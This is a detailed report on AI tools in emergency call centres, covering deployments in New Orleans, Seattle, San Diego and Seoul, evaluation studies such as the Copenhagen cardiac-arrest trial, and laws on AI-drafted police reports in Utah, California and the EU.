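Dispatchers can't pause to check the evidence, as a judge can by asking to see the video when in doubt about an AI-drafted police report. If software mishears a house number, an ambulance may set off for the wrong address within seconds, before anyone has reviewed the record.

Waiting for a human call-taker can also be dangerous. Suppose 20 drivers report the same crash to a centre with four call-takers, who answer in order and spend 90 seconds on each call. A man who rings about a heart attack just after them waits seven and a half minutes. If software handles six of the crash calls, he waits four and a half minutes.

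### Tools that assist a call-taker

Sumter County, Florida, handles about 80,000 calls a year and uses a Motorola system to transcribe and summarise every 911 call, according to the Independent Tribune's *Artificial intelligence allows 911 operators to dispatch help faster*. The system also flags phrases such as "cardiac arrest" and "shooting", so dispatchers can send help while the call-taker is still asking questions. It needs no handover rule because a person is on the line throughout. The county's 911 coordinator described these benefits but gave no figure for how much sooner help leaves. A flag can also mislead a dispatcher who sees only the flag, for example when a caller says "it's not a cardiac arrest, he's breathing".

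In El Paso County, Texas, more than 40 agencies rely on a 911 district that uses AI to transcribe and translate calls. The district's director, Scott Calderwood, said in Route Fifty's *AI helps dispatch centers do more with less, El Paso official says* that this reduces confusion and errors, but he gave no figures. A month before a voice bot was due to start, he also expected it to cut the staff time for a non-emergency report from 15 or 20 minutes to under five. A person would read the bot's summary before assigning anyone.

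New Orleans's emergency call centre uses AI translation for the first part of a call, until a human interpreter joins, as its director explains in NTIA's *Improving 9-1-1 Operations with Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a set of US government case studies. Call-takers can't check the translation by ear, but the interpreter can correct mistakes, though perhaps after a car has left. These calls are rare, at close to 5,400 of 1.2 million in 2022, or about 15 a day, according to OPCD's *Orleans Parish Communication District at APCO 2023*. Even if the software mistranslated every one, the centre's overall error rate would rise by less than half a percentage point.

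Corti's software in Seattle goes further and recommends a decision. It listens to all the Fire Department's 911 medical calls. Beekman (2026) reported in *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls* that since December 2023 the software has shown dispatchers prompts suggesting that they transfer some callers to a nurse line in Texas. The dispatcher decides, and the department says it doesn't penalise anyone for ignoring a prompt.

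The department's medical director credited the prompts with a 50% increase in transfers, which a spokesperson later corrected to 32%. Neither figure measures whether patients benefited. A transfer frees an ambulance if the caller has a minor problem, but it may delay care for a seriously ill caller by hours. The city doesn't track how long nurse-line patients wait for an ambulance. The department had also hoped the prompts would make dispatchers more consistent, but the medical director said dispatchers still used the nurse line at different rates. The University of Washington is now evaluating the system, according to Beekman in *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage*.

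### Answering the non-emergency line

In Axios' *No, AI isn't answering all of New Orleans' 911 calls* (2026), Karl Fasold, who runs the city's 911 and 311 centre, said that if AI fails on a non-emergency call, "it's not a tragedy, it's an inconvenience." That is true of most such calls, but some people who ring non-emergency lines have emergencies. The chief executive of Aurelian, which sells a voice agent called Ava, told the Independent Tribune that about 600 people rang one centre's non-emergency line within two hours about a power cut. One of them depended on a medical device that had stopped working, and the AI connected that caller to a 911 operator. This is the vendor's own account, and vendors have little reason to publicise calls their software missed.

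Centres use different signals to identify callers who need a dispatcher. TMJ4's *Mixed reaction on Waukesha County Communications' switch to AI for non-emergency calls* reports that the Wisconsin county's AI system, Ava, transfers calls when it detects words such as "fire" and "smoke", or background noises that suggest an emergency. CBS 58's *Waukesha County dispatch center to use AI to answer non-emergency calls* describes a test call in which reporters mentioned chest pain and Ava transferred them to a dispatcher.

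Stephen Wood, a Northeastern University professor and former air-ambulance paramedic, says in Northeastern Global News' *911 gets an AI assist* (2026) that some callers say a patient has "the sugar" when they mean a diabetic emergency. This is a harder test for an AI system than a report of chest pain. The San Diego County Sheriff's Office says its system, made by Hyper, analyses the caller's whole statement instead of searching for keywords. That might allow it to recognise Wood's example, but nobody has published such a test.

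| Centre | Call volume | When a person takes over | Reported effect | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arlington County, Virginia | 264,414 administrative calls in 2022 | The caller answers "no" or opts out | 22,167 fewer administrative calls in the first half of 2024 than in the first half of 2022 | The centre's operations manager |
| San Diego County Sheriff, California | Nearly 400,000 non-emergency calls a year | The AI is unsure or the caller asks | Almost 20% of calls diverted from dispatchers in the first week | Sheriff's office |
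| Volusia County, Florida | About 1,000 non-emergency calls a day | The AI detects an emergency | 98.5% of non-emergency reports "resolved" | County officials |
| Waukesha and La Crosse counties, Wisconsin | More than 50,000 calls answered by AI | The caller uses a "hot word" or seems to be in danger | No measured effect reported | – |
| Peel Region, Ontario | About 300,000 non-emergency calls a year | The AI detects an emergency or can't help, or the caller asks | No measured effect reported | – |

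Arlington has the longest record. Its system asks why the person is calling, matches the answer to a topic such as storm damage, checks the match with a yes-or-no question and offers to text a link. Kane, in *Use of AI for Non-Emergency Call Diversion in PSAPs*, attributes the fall of 22,167 calls to AI. But the county also hired a contractor to take notices of private towing, which had produced 19,318 dispatch entries in 2022. If the contractor was handling all these notices by 2024, this alone could explain more than 40% of the fall.

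San Diego's evidence covers a much shorter period. GovTech's *San Diego Sheriff Taps AI for Non-Emergency Calls* (2026) reports that callers whom the AI passed to a dispatcher waited an average of 128 seconds one Tuesday in March, compared with 211 seconds on the same day a year earlier, but that Tuesday may have been unusually quiet. The handover rule also has a gap, because callers join the queue if the AI can't classify their call or if they ask for a person. Someone whose emergency the AI doesn't recognise would therefore wait about two minutes. They might have waited longer under the old system, since GovTech's *San Diego County Sheriff Uses AI on Non-Emergency Calls* describes holds of five to ten minutes as fairly common.

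The 98.5% figure for Volusia County, from Fox 35's *Volusia County using AI to help with non-emergency calls*, is hard to interpret without a definition of "resolved". According to NTIA, the 911 director in Monterey County, California, counted 9,635 calls in April 2024, of which the AI finished 2,920 (30%) without a call-taker. Volusia's callers are unlikely to be so much easier to help, so the two counties are probably counting different things.

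Taking routine calls away may also make the job harder for the staff who remain. Brandon Abley of the National Emergency Number Association, a professional body for 911 centres, warned that these staff could face more mental strain if nearly every call they answer is an emergency, according to NCJA, a US criminal justice association.

### The New Orleans crash tool

In New Orleans, AI speaks to some 911 callers. The Orleans Parish Communication District (OPCD), which runs the city's 911 centre, receives more than a thousand emergency calls a day, and a single crash can prompt 20 or more. Since autumn 2023 the district has used a tool from Carbyne, which Axon later bought, to handle repeat reports.

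According to OPCD's *No, New Orleans 911 is NOT replacing humans with AI* (2026), the tool answers only if every call-taker is busy and the call comes from within 200 metres of a crash already reported. It tells the caller that she has reached New Orleans 911 and asks whether she is calling about the accident at a named location. Any answer other than "yes", in any language, returns her to the queue for a person. If she says yes, the tool tells her that 911 knows about the crash and that she should stay on the line if she was involved or has more information, but may otherwise hang up.

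The district told Fox News that the tool can't end a call, send responders or decide how urgent a call is. The tool also isn't a large language model, so its record provides little evidence about voice agents that use one.

The main results come from a report by the company Carbyne, *How New Orleans 911 Achieved a 30% Reduction in Redundant Calls*. It says the tool triaged more than 3,500 "events" in 90 days, about 40 a day, and cut redundant calls among them by over 30%. It also says distressed callers got an answer "up to 40 seconds quicker on average", which mixes up a maximum and an average.

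Fasold estimates that the tool saves at least two hours of call-taker time a day, according to GovTech's *New Orleans Is Latest to Answer Nonemergency Calls With AI*. Carbyne's figures suggest less. The company expects the tool to handle six of every 20 crash calls and save up to 16 minutes, or 2.67 minutes per call. If each event is one call and 30% of them end without a person, the saving is:

40 × 0.30 × 2.67 = 32 minutes a day

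The tool may be taking more calls now. In *New Orleans 911 using AI to handle some calls*, Fasold told WWL that 911 callers reach a human 90% of the time. If the AI answers the other 10%, it takes about 100 calls a day, and the same calculation gives 80 minutes. Two hours looks optimistic but possible, and even 80 minutes would help the centre, which Fasold describes as about 40% short of full staffing.

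Some of the centre's statistics would improve even if nobody reached a person sooner. The centre no longer counts a call as abandoned when the caller says yes and hangs up, which lowers the abandonment rate and saves staff from having to ring back.

The best evidence on safety is the district's own review of every call the tool handled in its first three months, which found no false positives or false negatives. If it handled about 3,500 calls in that time, the true error rate could still be as high as one in 1,170 (at 95% confidence), or roughly one error a month.

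### The disputed headline

In the summer of 2026, many people learned about the tool from a misleading article in the Shreveport Times. Tyler (2026) wrote in *New Orleans will use AI to answer 911 calls* that the district was "currently testing" the tool, and the full headline ended with "instead of a human". The article is dated 28 July, but the district says it appeared on 6 August. The New York Post, Fox and Newsweek ran similar versions, according to Axios, and worried residents called City Council members and the mayor's office.

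The district replied that it was "absolutely not" replacing staff and that the reporter had never contacted it. On 10 August the newspaper changed the headline to *New Orleans hoping limited AI use could speed response for emergencies* (Tyler, 2026). It apologised the next day in an editor's note, admitting that the original "did not meet our editorial standards". OPCD reproduced the note in *Shreveport Times apologizes for incorrect story on AI & New Orleans 911* (2026).

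AI answers some 911 calls in New Orleans. The original article explained that the tool handled repeat reports and transferred other callers to a human, but the headline wrongly suggested that AI was replacing call-takers. Testing of the tool had ended nearly three years earlier.

Official accounts have varied too. Fasold's statement in *OPCD responds to article on use of AI* gives two years of use instead of nearly three. The earlier GovTech article, which came from a New Orleans newspaper, reported that every caller inside the radius went "immediately" to the AI, without limiting this to times when staff were busy. That limit matters because a tool that answered while a call-taker was free would delay callers for no benefit.

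### Hard cases for the rule

The New Orleans rule sends almost every doubtful answer back to the queue. Its weak point is a mistaken "yes".

A circle with a radius of 200 metres covers about 12.6 hectares, or several city blocks. A driver who sees a new crash around the corner from the reported one may say yes, hear that 911 knows about it, and hang up. Naming the location helps only if she knows which street she is on.

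Human dispatchers can also mistake a new incident for one already reported. Wood recalls a team treating a critically injured patient when a call came in about a similar injury nearby. Dispatchers assumed it was the same incident until someone wondered why anyone would call 20 minutes later, with helicopters already overhead. The call was about a different crash. The New Orleans tool asks one question and cannot follow up on such a doubt.

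If a caller inside the radius of a crash tells the tool "No, a man's been stabbed", it correctly returns her to the queue. She still has to wait, because the tool answers only when every call-taker is busy, and the district's explanation leaves open whether she keeps her original place. Without the tool, however, she might have been behind a dozen people reporting the crash. A fight between the drivers would be more difficult, because a caller who says "yes, and now one of them has a knife" has to realise that the knife counts as further information and stay on the line.

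Silence doesn't count as a yes, so a caller who cannot speak goes back to the queue, and staff ring back if the call drops. A ringing phone could endanger someone hiding from an attacker, but that risk exists without AI. The rule also correctly handles victims of domestic violence who pretend to order a pizza, an example Wood mentions. But a victim whose attacker is listening might say yes because it is the safest answer to give aloud. A human call-taker might notice the fear in her voice.

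The tool recognises "yes" in several languages and returns callers it can't understand to the queue. The district also trained it on local 911 recordings so that it would cope with New Orleans accents and street names. The risk is that a caller with poor English catches only the word "accident" and says yes when he means a different accident or is only showing that he is listening.

### Seoul's emergency callbot

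Seoul's AI influences who gets help first, while New Orleans's tool only identifies repeat reports. Since March 2025, a callbot has answered calls to 119, South Korea's fire and ambulance number, when there are too many for staff to take. It can handle up to 240 callers at once. According to the Seoul Metropolitan Government (2025), it asks what has happened and where, then passes urgent cases to staff first.

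City figures in Asia Business Daily's *AI to Handle 119 Emergency Calls Without Waiting* show 11,434 reports in the first four months, of which the callbot classified 2,250, about 20%, as urgent. The figures omit an important number, which is how many of the other 9,184 were also urgent. The city planned to extend the service to some calls at ordinary times, with staff monitoring the AI's answers live at first. This monitoring is good protection, but it uses the staff time that the callbot is supposed to save.

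### Documented failures and complaints

There are no known deaths or injuries clearly caused by AI in these centres, and no confirmed cases of a wrong translation, a wrong location or an AI outage that delayed help.

OECD's *Seattle Fire Department Secretly Uses AI to Triage 911 Calls* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public incident monitor, makes the most serious accusation, linking Corti's software to delayed ambulances and a wrongful-death lawsuit. The lawsuit concerned Pamela Hogan, 71, who waited more than ten hours for an ambulance in 2022 after being transferred to the nurse line, and later died. The live prompts began in December 2023, so they can't have influenced her transfer. However, the city had exempted ambulances ordered by the nurse line from its time limits, and that exemption still applied when the prompts began sending more callers there. The prompts could therefore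 contribute to a similar death, and the city might not find out because it doesn't track the waits.

The closest thing to a documented failure happened in New Orleans on 1 January 2025, when a man drove a truck into a crowd on Bourbon Street. In an article republished by GovTech, Fasold said that an AI agent answered the first two 911 callers and passed them to a call-taker, and that the system listed the attack as a hit-and-run for about 20 seconds. It isn't clear whether the AI or a person chose that label. Even if the AI did, a call-taker who heard that a truck had hit people might well have chosen the same one. There is no evidence that the 20 seconds delayed help.

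The incident is also hard to reconcile with the district's rule. The AI should have taken those first calls only if someone had already reported another crash within 200 metres and every call-taker was busy. That could have happened in the early hours of New Year's Day, but the district doesn't mention the attack in its explanation of the tool.

Other criticisms are about consent and openness. Seattle used its prompts for more than two years without telling callers or holding a public review. New Orleans doesn't tell callers that they are speaking to AI, although the voice is obviously not human. OECD's *New Orleans Used AI to Answer 911 Calls Without Public Disclosure* (2026) lists the secrecy alongside misrouting, which is a risk rather than a recorded event. People calling for an ambulance can't choose another provider, so the complaint is reasonable even if the software has never hurt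 anyone.

The small number of known failures is weak evidence of safety, because a call in which the caller mistakenly says "yes" sounds like a success on the recording. New Orleans could look for such calls by checking whether a new incident appears within 200 metres soon after a caller says yes and hangs up.

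## Tests and surveys of dispatch tools

Call centres rarely find out which callers their software has mishandled. Researchers can avoid this problem by testing the software on recorded or invented calls for which someone has already decided the right answer.

### Simulated callers in Nashville

Nashville's emergency call centre trains staff with a language model that plays the caller. Chen and Ma (2026), in *Empowering 9-1-1 Calltaking Training with Generative AI*, report that 190 people used the system in 1,120 sessions over six months. Trainers choose from 57 types of incident and 100 caller profiles, which vary in age, mood and command of English. Trainees take the calls on ordinary equipment, and the system then lists which protocol steps they completed and which they missed.

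The recordings total 5,244 minutes, or about 87 hours, across all trainees. A single new call-taker can need up to 720 hours of one-to-one instruction, so the system has not yet replaced much of the trainers' work.

The system assesses calls against the rulebook, which the centre's experts broke into more than a thousand requirements. The researchers wrote these in temporal logic, a formal notation for what must happen and when. For example, the call-taker should warn the caller not to raise a limb bitten by a snake, but should advise raising it for other animal bites. The system uses a model only to identify whether the caller mentioned a snake and what the call-taker advised, then applies fixed rules to check whether the advice was right.

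*LogiDebrief* (Chen, An and colleagues, 2025) tested this method on 1,244 real calls that the centre's quality reviewers had already scored. With GPT-4o, the method achieved F1 scores of 94% to 96%. (F1 combines the share of a system's answers that are right with the share of right answers it finds.) With the manual and worked examples but not the logic, GPT-4o scored about 88% on individual items and 59% on completing a whole form correctly. The 2026 paper's "94.3-95.9 percent agreement with expert assessments" appears to be the same result, so it does not measure the accuracy of the newer models in the training system. Current models might need the logic less.

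The method's 94% score on whole forms looks odd because it is almost as high as its score on individual items. If a form had just four independent items, each with a 95% chance of being right, the whole form would be right only 81% of the time. Either the errors were concentrated in a few calls or the two scores are not directly comparable.

Experienced call-takers also make few mistakes, so the real calls contained few errors for the software to detect. The team therefore generated 13,200 simulated calls in which a scripted call-taker knew only 25%, 50% or 75% of the requirements. The software scored about as high on these as on the real calls, but language models had helped write them, which may have made them easier for another model to interpret than real recordings.

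The reported time saving is too high. Chen and colleagues estimate that the tool saved 311.85 hours on 1,701 calls, which is exactly 11 minutes per call. But people also reviewed 1,244 of those calls. Counting only the 457 that the tool reviewed alone reduces the saving to 84 hours. The same correction reduces the claimed increase in review coverage from 74–85% to 20–23%. The smaller increase would still be useful to a centre whose staff can review only 3.32% of calls.

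Trainees sometimes blamed the software for their own mistakes. One complained of getting no credit for verifying an address, but the recording showed that the trainee had asked for the address and moved on without checking the spelling or the cross-street. Quality reviewers found that 28% of error reports were due to trainees' mistakes. In the other 72%, the evidence did not show a trainee's mistake, so a centre should not dismiss such complaints.

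In Chen and Ma's study, the share of trainees who finished the difficult sessions rose from 76% to 89% after the system began to mention what they had done well. This suggests that the trainees were more willing to practise, but not necessarily more skilled. Chen and Ma did not measure whether they later handled live calls better.

### Triage from written cases

Research on language models for emergency triage still relies mainly on written or simulated cases. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (Lee, Kim and Chang, 2026) found 18 studies published since 2021. Only two used a language model as the main system, and neither tested it on real calls.

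In one test, GPT-4o mini had to choose the most urgent of four ambulance requests. It agreed with a panel of paramedics 76.5% of the time, and 93.8% of the time when the paramedics were unanimous, which means many of the disagreements were over cases that also divided the paramedics. The other test, *DispatchMAS* (2026), simulated conversations between dispatchers and callers. Physicians judged the advice appropriate in 91% of cases.

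Lee and colleagues excluded conference papers and preprints, where much of the newest work on language models appears. In *ALLMTS*, Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues (2026) tested triage from the brief notes taken on nurse advice lines. Models asked directly for a decision over-triaged, or recommended more urgent care than the caller needed, at rates of up to 50%. The team's system, which makes the model select a nursing guideline and answer its questions, cut the rate to 2% or less on the same subset of cases. All the researchers work for Vstorm, the company behind the system, but the results fit Nashville's finding that a model does better when it answers narrow questions and fixed rules handle the remaining steps.

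A finished note is also easier to assess than a conversation. Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, gave six models hospital triage conversations a portion at a time. Language models generated 425 of the conversations, and clinicians wrote the other 50. As a conversation went on, the models picked out relevant facts but gave the correct urgency level a lower probability. If the same happened on an emergency line, a model might treat a call that began with "my dad fell over" as a simple fall, even after the caller added that the father could no longer lift one arm.

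*Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how 11 models rated invented transcripts of 911 police calls on a five-level priority scale. Each transcript had two versions, which differed only in a person's religious appearance, gender or race. The average difference in rating was 0.015 of a level when violence was clearly in progress and 0.207 of a level in ambiguous situations.

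The direction of the bias varied. In English, Islamic dress or a Muslim name raised the urgency of a call about a bag left in a subway station by an average of 0.39 of a level. When a caller reported that a man had followed them home, describing the man as Black lowered the call's urgency by 0.22. Gender made about twice as much difference in Mandarin as in English.

The study's 19,800 ratings came from only 15 pairs of scripts, so it can't show how often real calls would be affected. It also measured consistency rather than accuracy. Guey and colleagues wrote a hostage scenario with casualties to represent the highest level, ECHO, but they report that every model rated it one level lower, whatever the suspect's appearance.

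### Distress, accents and translation

Speech-recognition studies usually report the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. *TRIDENT* (2025), a proposed triage system for callers with Caribbean accents, puts the usual rate for standard English below 5%. The table compares results for harder speech, using emergency-call figures from Lee and colleagues' review and Jamaican figures from *TRIDENT*.

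| Speech | Software | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Real emergency calls in Brazilian Portuguese | Best of three models | 42% |
| Simulated emergency calls in French | Whisper | 36% |
| Simulated emergency calls in French | A model trained on similar calls | 16% |
| Jamaican Patois, not emergency calls | Whisper | 89% |
| Jamaican Patois, not emergency calls | Whisper after training on Caribbean speech | 30% |

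The Brazilian study dates from 2023, and newer software may do better. None of these tests used real 911 calls in English. The error rate counts every word equally, although a wrong house number matters far more than a dropped "um".

Software that detects distress in a caller's voice doesn't solve the problem. *TRIDENT* cites research in which emotion recognition was 63% accurate in the laboratory but 45.6% accurate on real emergency calls. A caller can also sound as upset about lost keys as about a house fire.

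There is even less evidence on translation. *LLM-Powered Automatic Translation and Urgency in Crisis Scenarios* (2026) found that translation quality collapsed for languages with little training data. When models rated the urgency of the same situation in different languages, their ratings varied widely, while people's ratings stayed consistent. A centre that tested its software only in English and Spanish could therefore miss serious problems in a less common language.

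One South African study in Lee and colleagues' review used machine translation on transcripts of real emergency calls, some of them in isiZulu and Sesotho. It tested whether software could then identify sepsis, a heart attack or cardiac arrest, but did not measure the accuracy of the translations. The software was right in 19 of 20 test cases (95%), which is compatible with a true accuracy as low as 75%.

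### An alert that dispatchers didn't need or didn't follow

The Copenhagen trial of a cardiac-arrest alert, published in 2021, is the clearest demonstration that accurate software may not improve dispatchers' decisions. The software, a classifier rather than a language model, analyzed calls to 112 and estimated, second by second, the probability that the patient's heart had stopped. When the probability passed a threshold, the system randomly showed the dispatcher an alert or withheld it.

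Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, randomised 5,242 calls and analysed the 654 that met their criteria and a national registry confirmed as cardiac arrests. Dispatchers recognised 93.1% of these arrests with the software's alert and 90.5% without it (P = 0.15), taking about 1.7 minutes in both groups. Yet across all 169,049 calls the software processed, it detected 85.0% of arrests, while dispatchers detected 77.5%.

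One reason for this result is that the trial included only cardiac arrests that the software had detected, and dispatchers recognised nine in ten of those without help. Even if they had followed every alert, recognition could have risen by only 9.5 percentage points, less than the ten-point improvement the trial was designed to detect. The 95% confidence interval for the actual difference, calculated from the published counts, runs from about 2 points worse to 7 points better, so the alert may have had a useful effect that the trial was too small to confirm.

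False alarms are another part. Only 1,110 of the 169,049 calls were eligible arrests, so even a low false-alarm rate produced many false alerts:

True alerts: 0.85 × 1,110 = 944

False alerts: 0.026 × 167,939 = 4,366

Share of alerts that were true: 944 ÷ (944 + 4,366) = 17.8%

When dispatchers themselves suspected a cardiac arrest, they were right 55.8% of the time. Dispatchers who have seen four false alerts for every true one have good reason to keep asking their own questions. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* points out that the software also gave them no explanation for its alerts.

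The timing suggests that dispatchers did that. On average, they recognised an arrest 20 seconds after seeing an alert, and 22 seconds after the system generated an alert but didn't show it to them.

If dispatchers had followed every alert in both groups, they would have caught 54 more cardiac arrests but sent 1,519 more ambulances, about 28 for each extra arrest. That might be worthwhile, since a patient in cardiac arrest needs resuscitation within minutes, but a centre short of ambulances would have to consider who else was waiting. Blomberg and colleagues concluded that dispatchers needed more training with the tool and that the tool needed to produce fewer false alerts.

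According to Lee and colleagues, a 2023 analysis of the Copenhagen software's errors found that it often missed cardiac arrests when callers described symptoms misleadingly, said the patient was breathing normally or faced a language barrier. Dispatchers also find these calls difficult, so the software may help them least when they most need it.

A second randomised trial, in Sweden, had a slightly better result. Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, studied 1,245 situations in which several lower-priority patients were waiting for the next free ambulance. In half of them, the screen marked the patient with the highest predicted risk. The ambulance went to the sickest patient, judged by later vital signs, in 68.3% of situations with the marking and 62.5% without it.

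The result was only just significant (P = 0.047), and the team stopped before its planned 1,500 situations because the study had to go into a doctoral thesis. Still, advice might plausibly work better here than in Copenhagen. The ambulance was going to one of the patients anyway, so following the software did not require sending another. In Copenhagen, following an alert meant sending an ambulance and a doctor to what was usually a false alarm.

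### How many emergencies a good system misses

Non-emergency lines face a similar problem with rare events. Suppose an AI agent answers 10,000 calls, 0.5% of them hide an emergency, and the agent recognises 98% of those. The expected number it misses is:

calls × share hiding an emergency × share of those missed

10,000 × 0.005 × 0.02 = 1

The rates are invented because the centres that use such agents have not published real ones. The table changes one or two numbers at a time.

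| Change to the example | Hidden emergencies | Expected misses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 1 |
| 100,000 calls | 500 | 10 |
| 0.1% of calls hide an emergency | 10 | 0.2 |
| 2% of calls hide an emergency | 200 | 4 |
| The agent recognises 99.5% | 50 | 0.25 |
| The agent recognises 90% | 50 | 5 |
| 2% hide an emergency and the agent recognises 90% | 200 | 20 |

At San Diego's volume of nearly 400,000 calls a year, the original rates would produce about 40 misses annually. But there could easily be none in a short pilot. If the agent has a 98% chance of recognising each of 50 emergencies, it has a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of recognising them all.

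A centre would need a much larger test to show that an agent catches at least 98% of hidden emergencies. Even if the agent missed none, the test would have to include about 150 of them to give 95% confidence in that rate. If 0.5% of calls involve a hidden emergency, staff would have to check about 30,000 calls, which would take 1,000 hours at two minutes each.

A centre can reduce misses by making the agent transfer calls more readily, but this also produces more false alarms. If the agent transferred 49 of the 50 emergencies and 5% of the 9,950 routine calls, staff would receive about 547 calls, and only 9% would be emergencies. That is manageable if the agent only passes on the caller, but less so if it marks each call as urgent.

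Copenhagen's trained dispatchers missed more than a fifth of cardiac arrests, so a centre should compare the emergencies its agent misses with those missed by the people who would otherwise answer the calls. It should also compare how long callers wait for each.

### Comfort with AI and actual use

Many people who work in 911 centres are open to AI, but surveys suggest that few centres were using it in 2025. Carbyne's *From Pressure to Progress* reports that 86% of the 1,379 respondents to that year's Pulse of 9-1-1 survey said they were at least somewhat comfortable with AI assisting in call-taking. Carbyne, which made the New Orleans crash tool, ran the survey with the National Emergency Number Association (NENA), according to NENA's *Third Annual "Pulse of 9-1-1" Report Now Available* (2025).

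The 86% includes both enthusiastic respondents and those who are only somewhat comfortable, and "assisting" could mean anything from producing a transcript to suggesting a priority. The method statement in Carbyne's *Third Annual Pulse of 9-1-1 Report Finds Burnout* (2025) describes respondents as public safety professionals in various roles, but omits how they were recruited and how many people declined. Carbyne's *The Future of Emergency Response in 2026* calls the same respondents "911 telecommunicators", a term for call-takers and dispatchers, and uses the figure to predict that AI-assisted call-taking will become standard.

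Adoption was far lower, with 4% of centres using automated tools to screen non-emergency calls, according to an article from the trade site EMS1 that the Stirm Group reposted. In 79% of centres, the same staff handled emergency and non-emergency calls. A vendor can present the low adoption as a large unmet need, but the centres may also have lacked money or good evidence that the tools worked.

LanguageLine, which sells human interpreting to 911 centres, has the opposite commercial interest. Its *AI & 911 Dispatch* cites the same 86% but adds that 93% of centres rely on human language services and fewer than 5% use automated interpretation or transcription. It attributes these figures to "industry research" without naming the study, so readers can't check who answered or what they were asked.

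The company also cites research on written hospital discharge instructions, in which up to 66% of machine-translated sets contained an inaccuracy and up to 6% contained an error that could cause harm. These figures are a reason for caution, but they don't measure error rates for spoken emergency calls or for human interpreters.

The 4% and the "less than 5%" measure different things, so neither confirms the other. A centre that transcribes every 911 call but screens no non-emergency calls would count only towards LanguageLine's figure. New Orleans uses both human and automated interpretation, so it could count towards both the 93% and the "less than 5%". The Pulse results date from June 2025, and many centres have announced AI agents since then, so its 4% is probably too low for late 2026.

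## Laws, prosecutors' policies and workplace checks

Utah and California appear to be the only US states with laws specifically on AI-drafted police reports. Both require a disclosure and a certification by the officer. Only California requires departments to keep the AI draft, and neither law penalizes departments that ignore it.

### What Utah and California require

Utah's SB 180, *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence*, took effect on 7 May 2025. It requires every law enforcement agency in the state to have a policy listing the generative AI tools its staff may use and the tasks they may use them for. California's SB 524, which is more detailed, took effect on 1 January 2026 as section 13663 of the California Penal Code.

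| | Utah, SB 180 | California, SB 524 |
|---|---|---|
| Records covered | Police reports and other law enforcement records made wholly or partly with generative AI | Official reports that AI drafts from camera footage or an officer's dictation |
| Disclosure | A disclaimer, in wording the agency chooses | A fixed sentence and the name of every AI program used |
| Certification | The author has read and reviewed the record for accuracy | The officer has reviewed the report and its facts are true and correct |
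| AI draft | No requirement | The agency keeps the first draft as long as the report |
| Audit log | No requirement | Identifies the user and the footage, and lasts as long as the report |
| Vendor's use of data | No requirement | Only for the agency's purposes or under a court order, with exceptions for fixing and improving the system |
| Penalty | None, but the agency's policy must mention possible discipline | None |

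Utah requires officers to certify what they did, while California requires them to certify that the report is true. If Pruitt read his draft attentively but missed an invented sentence about the driver's balance, his certification would be accurate in Utah and wrong in California, though an honest mistake is not perjury.

Utah's law covers more records. Its phrase "other law enforcement record" could include a translated interview or, in a police-run dispatch centre, a call summary. California's definition of AI covers tools that write narratives from camera recordings or from an officer's dictated report. It may not cover an officer typing notes into a public chatbot, which is the use a department is least able to monitor.

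A California department that uses Draft One has to turn on the setting that stores drafts, and it must keep each draft as long as it keeps the report, even if it deletes the video sooner. The audit log must identify the footage, but the section doesn't require the department to keep the footage or any notes the officer typed for the model, so the source of some sentences would remain unknown.

A vendor may not sell or share what the department gives it, but it may access processed data for "accuracy improvement, or system refinement". The FBI's rules on commercial use are stricter and still apply to any criminal justice information in the recording.

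Because there is no penalty, enforcement depends on police chiefs and judges' discretion. Neither statute gives a remedy to a defendant who discovers an unlabelled AI report.

The California Public Defenders Association sponsored the California law, and amendments in the Assembly narrowed the audit log and added the restrictions on vendors, according to *Law enforcement agencies*, a floor analysis of the bill by the California Legislature. In *Governor Signs Bill Requiring Law Enforcement to Disclose Use of AI*, Senator Jesse Arreguín's office quoted him as saying that hallucinations "happen at significant rates". That was true of the Hertfordshire pilot, but nobody has published a rate for the tools California's police use.

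No state appears to have passed a comparable law in 2026. Utah came close with SB 205, *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026), which would have made agencies publish their AI policies online. For each tool, the policy would have listed every available safeguard, such as forced edits, planted errors and limits by offence, and stated whether officers had to use each safeguard or could switch it off. Heber City residents could then have learned, without a records request, that their police had turned off planted errors. But a violation of the law would not have kept a report out of evidence.

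The Utah Senate passed SB 205 by 28 votes to none. The House killed the bill on 6 March by striking its enacting clause, according to the action log in FastDemocracy's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026). The session ended that day, so the bill may have run out of time.

### Rules for emergency calls

General AI laws currently affect 911 centres more than these two laws, which were not written with them in mind. The Texas Responsible AI Governance Act, in force since January 2026, requires government agencies to tell people in plain language when they are dealing with AI, according to *Navigating the Artificial Intelligence Governance Landscape*, a guide for police leaders (Felix, Kanewske and Elliott, 2026). The voice bot planned in El Paso County would presumably have to identify itself as AI. Disclosure lets callers ask for a person sooner, but it doesn't improve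 the bot's ability to recognise an emergency.

The main US associations for emergency call centres, NENA and APCO International, publish voluntary standards. Under NENA's standard for answering calls, centres should answer 90% of 911 calls within 15 seconds. A centre that counts a call as answered when software picks up could meet that target while the caller still waits for a person. A joint standard on quality assurance recommends reviewing at least 2% of calls. Neither association appears to have set a maximum rate at which an AI agent may miss emergencies.

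The European Union's AI Act is much more demanding. Under Annex III, a system is high-risk if it is intended to evaluate and classify emergency calls, to dispatch police, firefighters or medical crews, or to prioritize their dispatch. Software like Copenhagen's cardiac-arrest alert would most likely qualify. A tool that only transcribes calls might not, because the Act exempts narrow procedural tasks that don't materially influence a decision.

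For police, the list includes systems that evaluate the reliability of evidence during an investigation or prosecution. South Yorkshire's prototype, which points out inconsistencies between interviews and other documents, would arguably qualify if an EU force used it. A tool like Draft One probably would not, because it writes an account without assessing it. This is odd, because a wrong sentence in a report may do more damage than a wrong flag that an officer can check against two documents.

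Providers of high-risk systems must test their accuracy, build in logging and design them to allow human oversight. Organisations that use these systems must assign trained staff to oversee them and keep the logs for at least six months. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, although each member state decides whether to fine its own public bodies.

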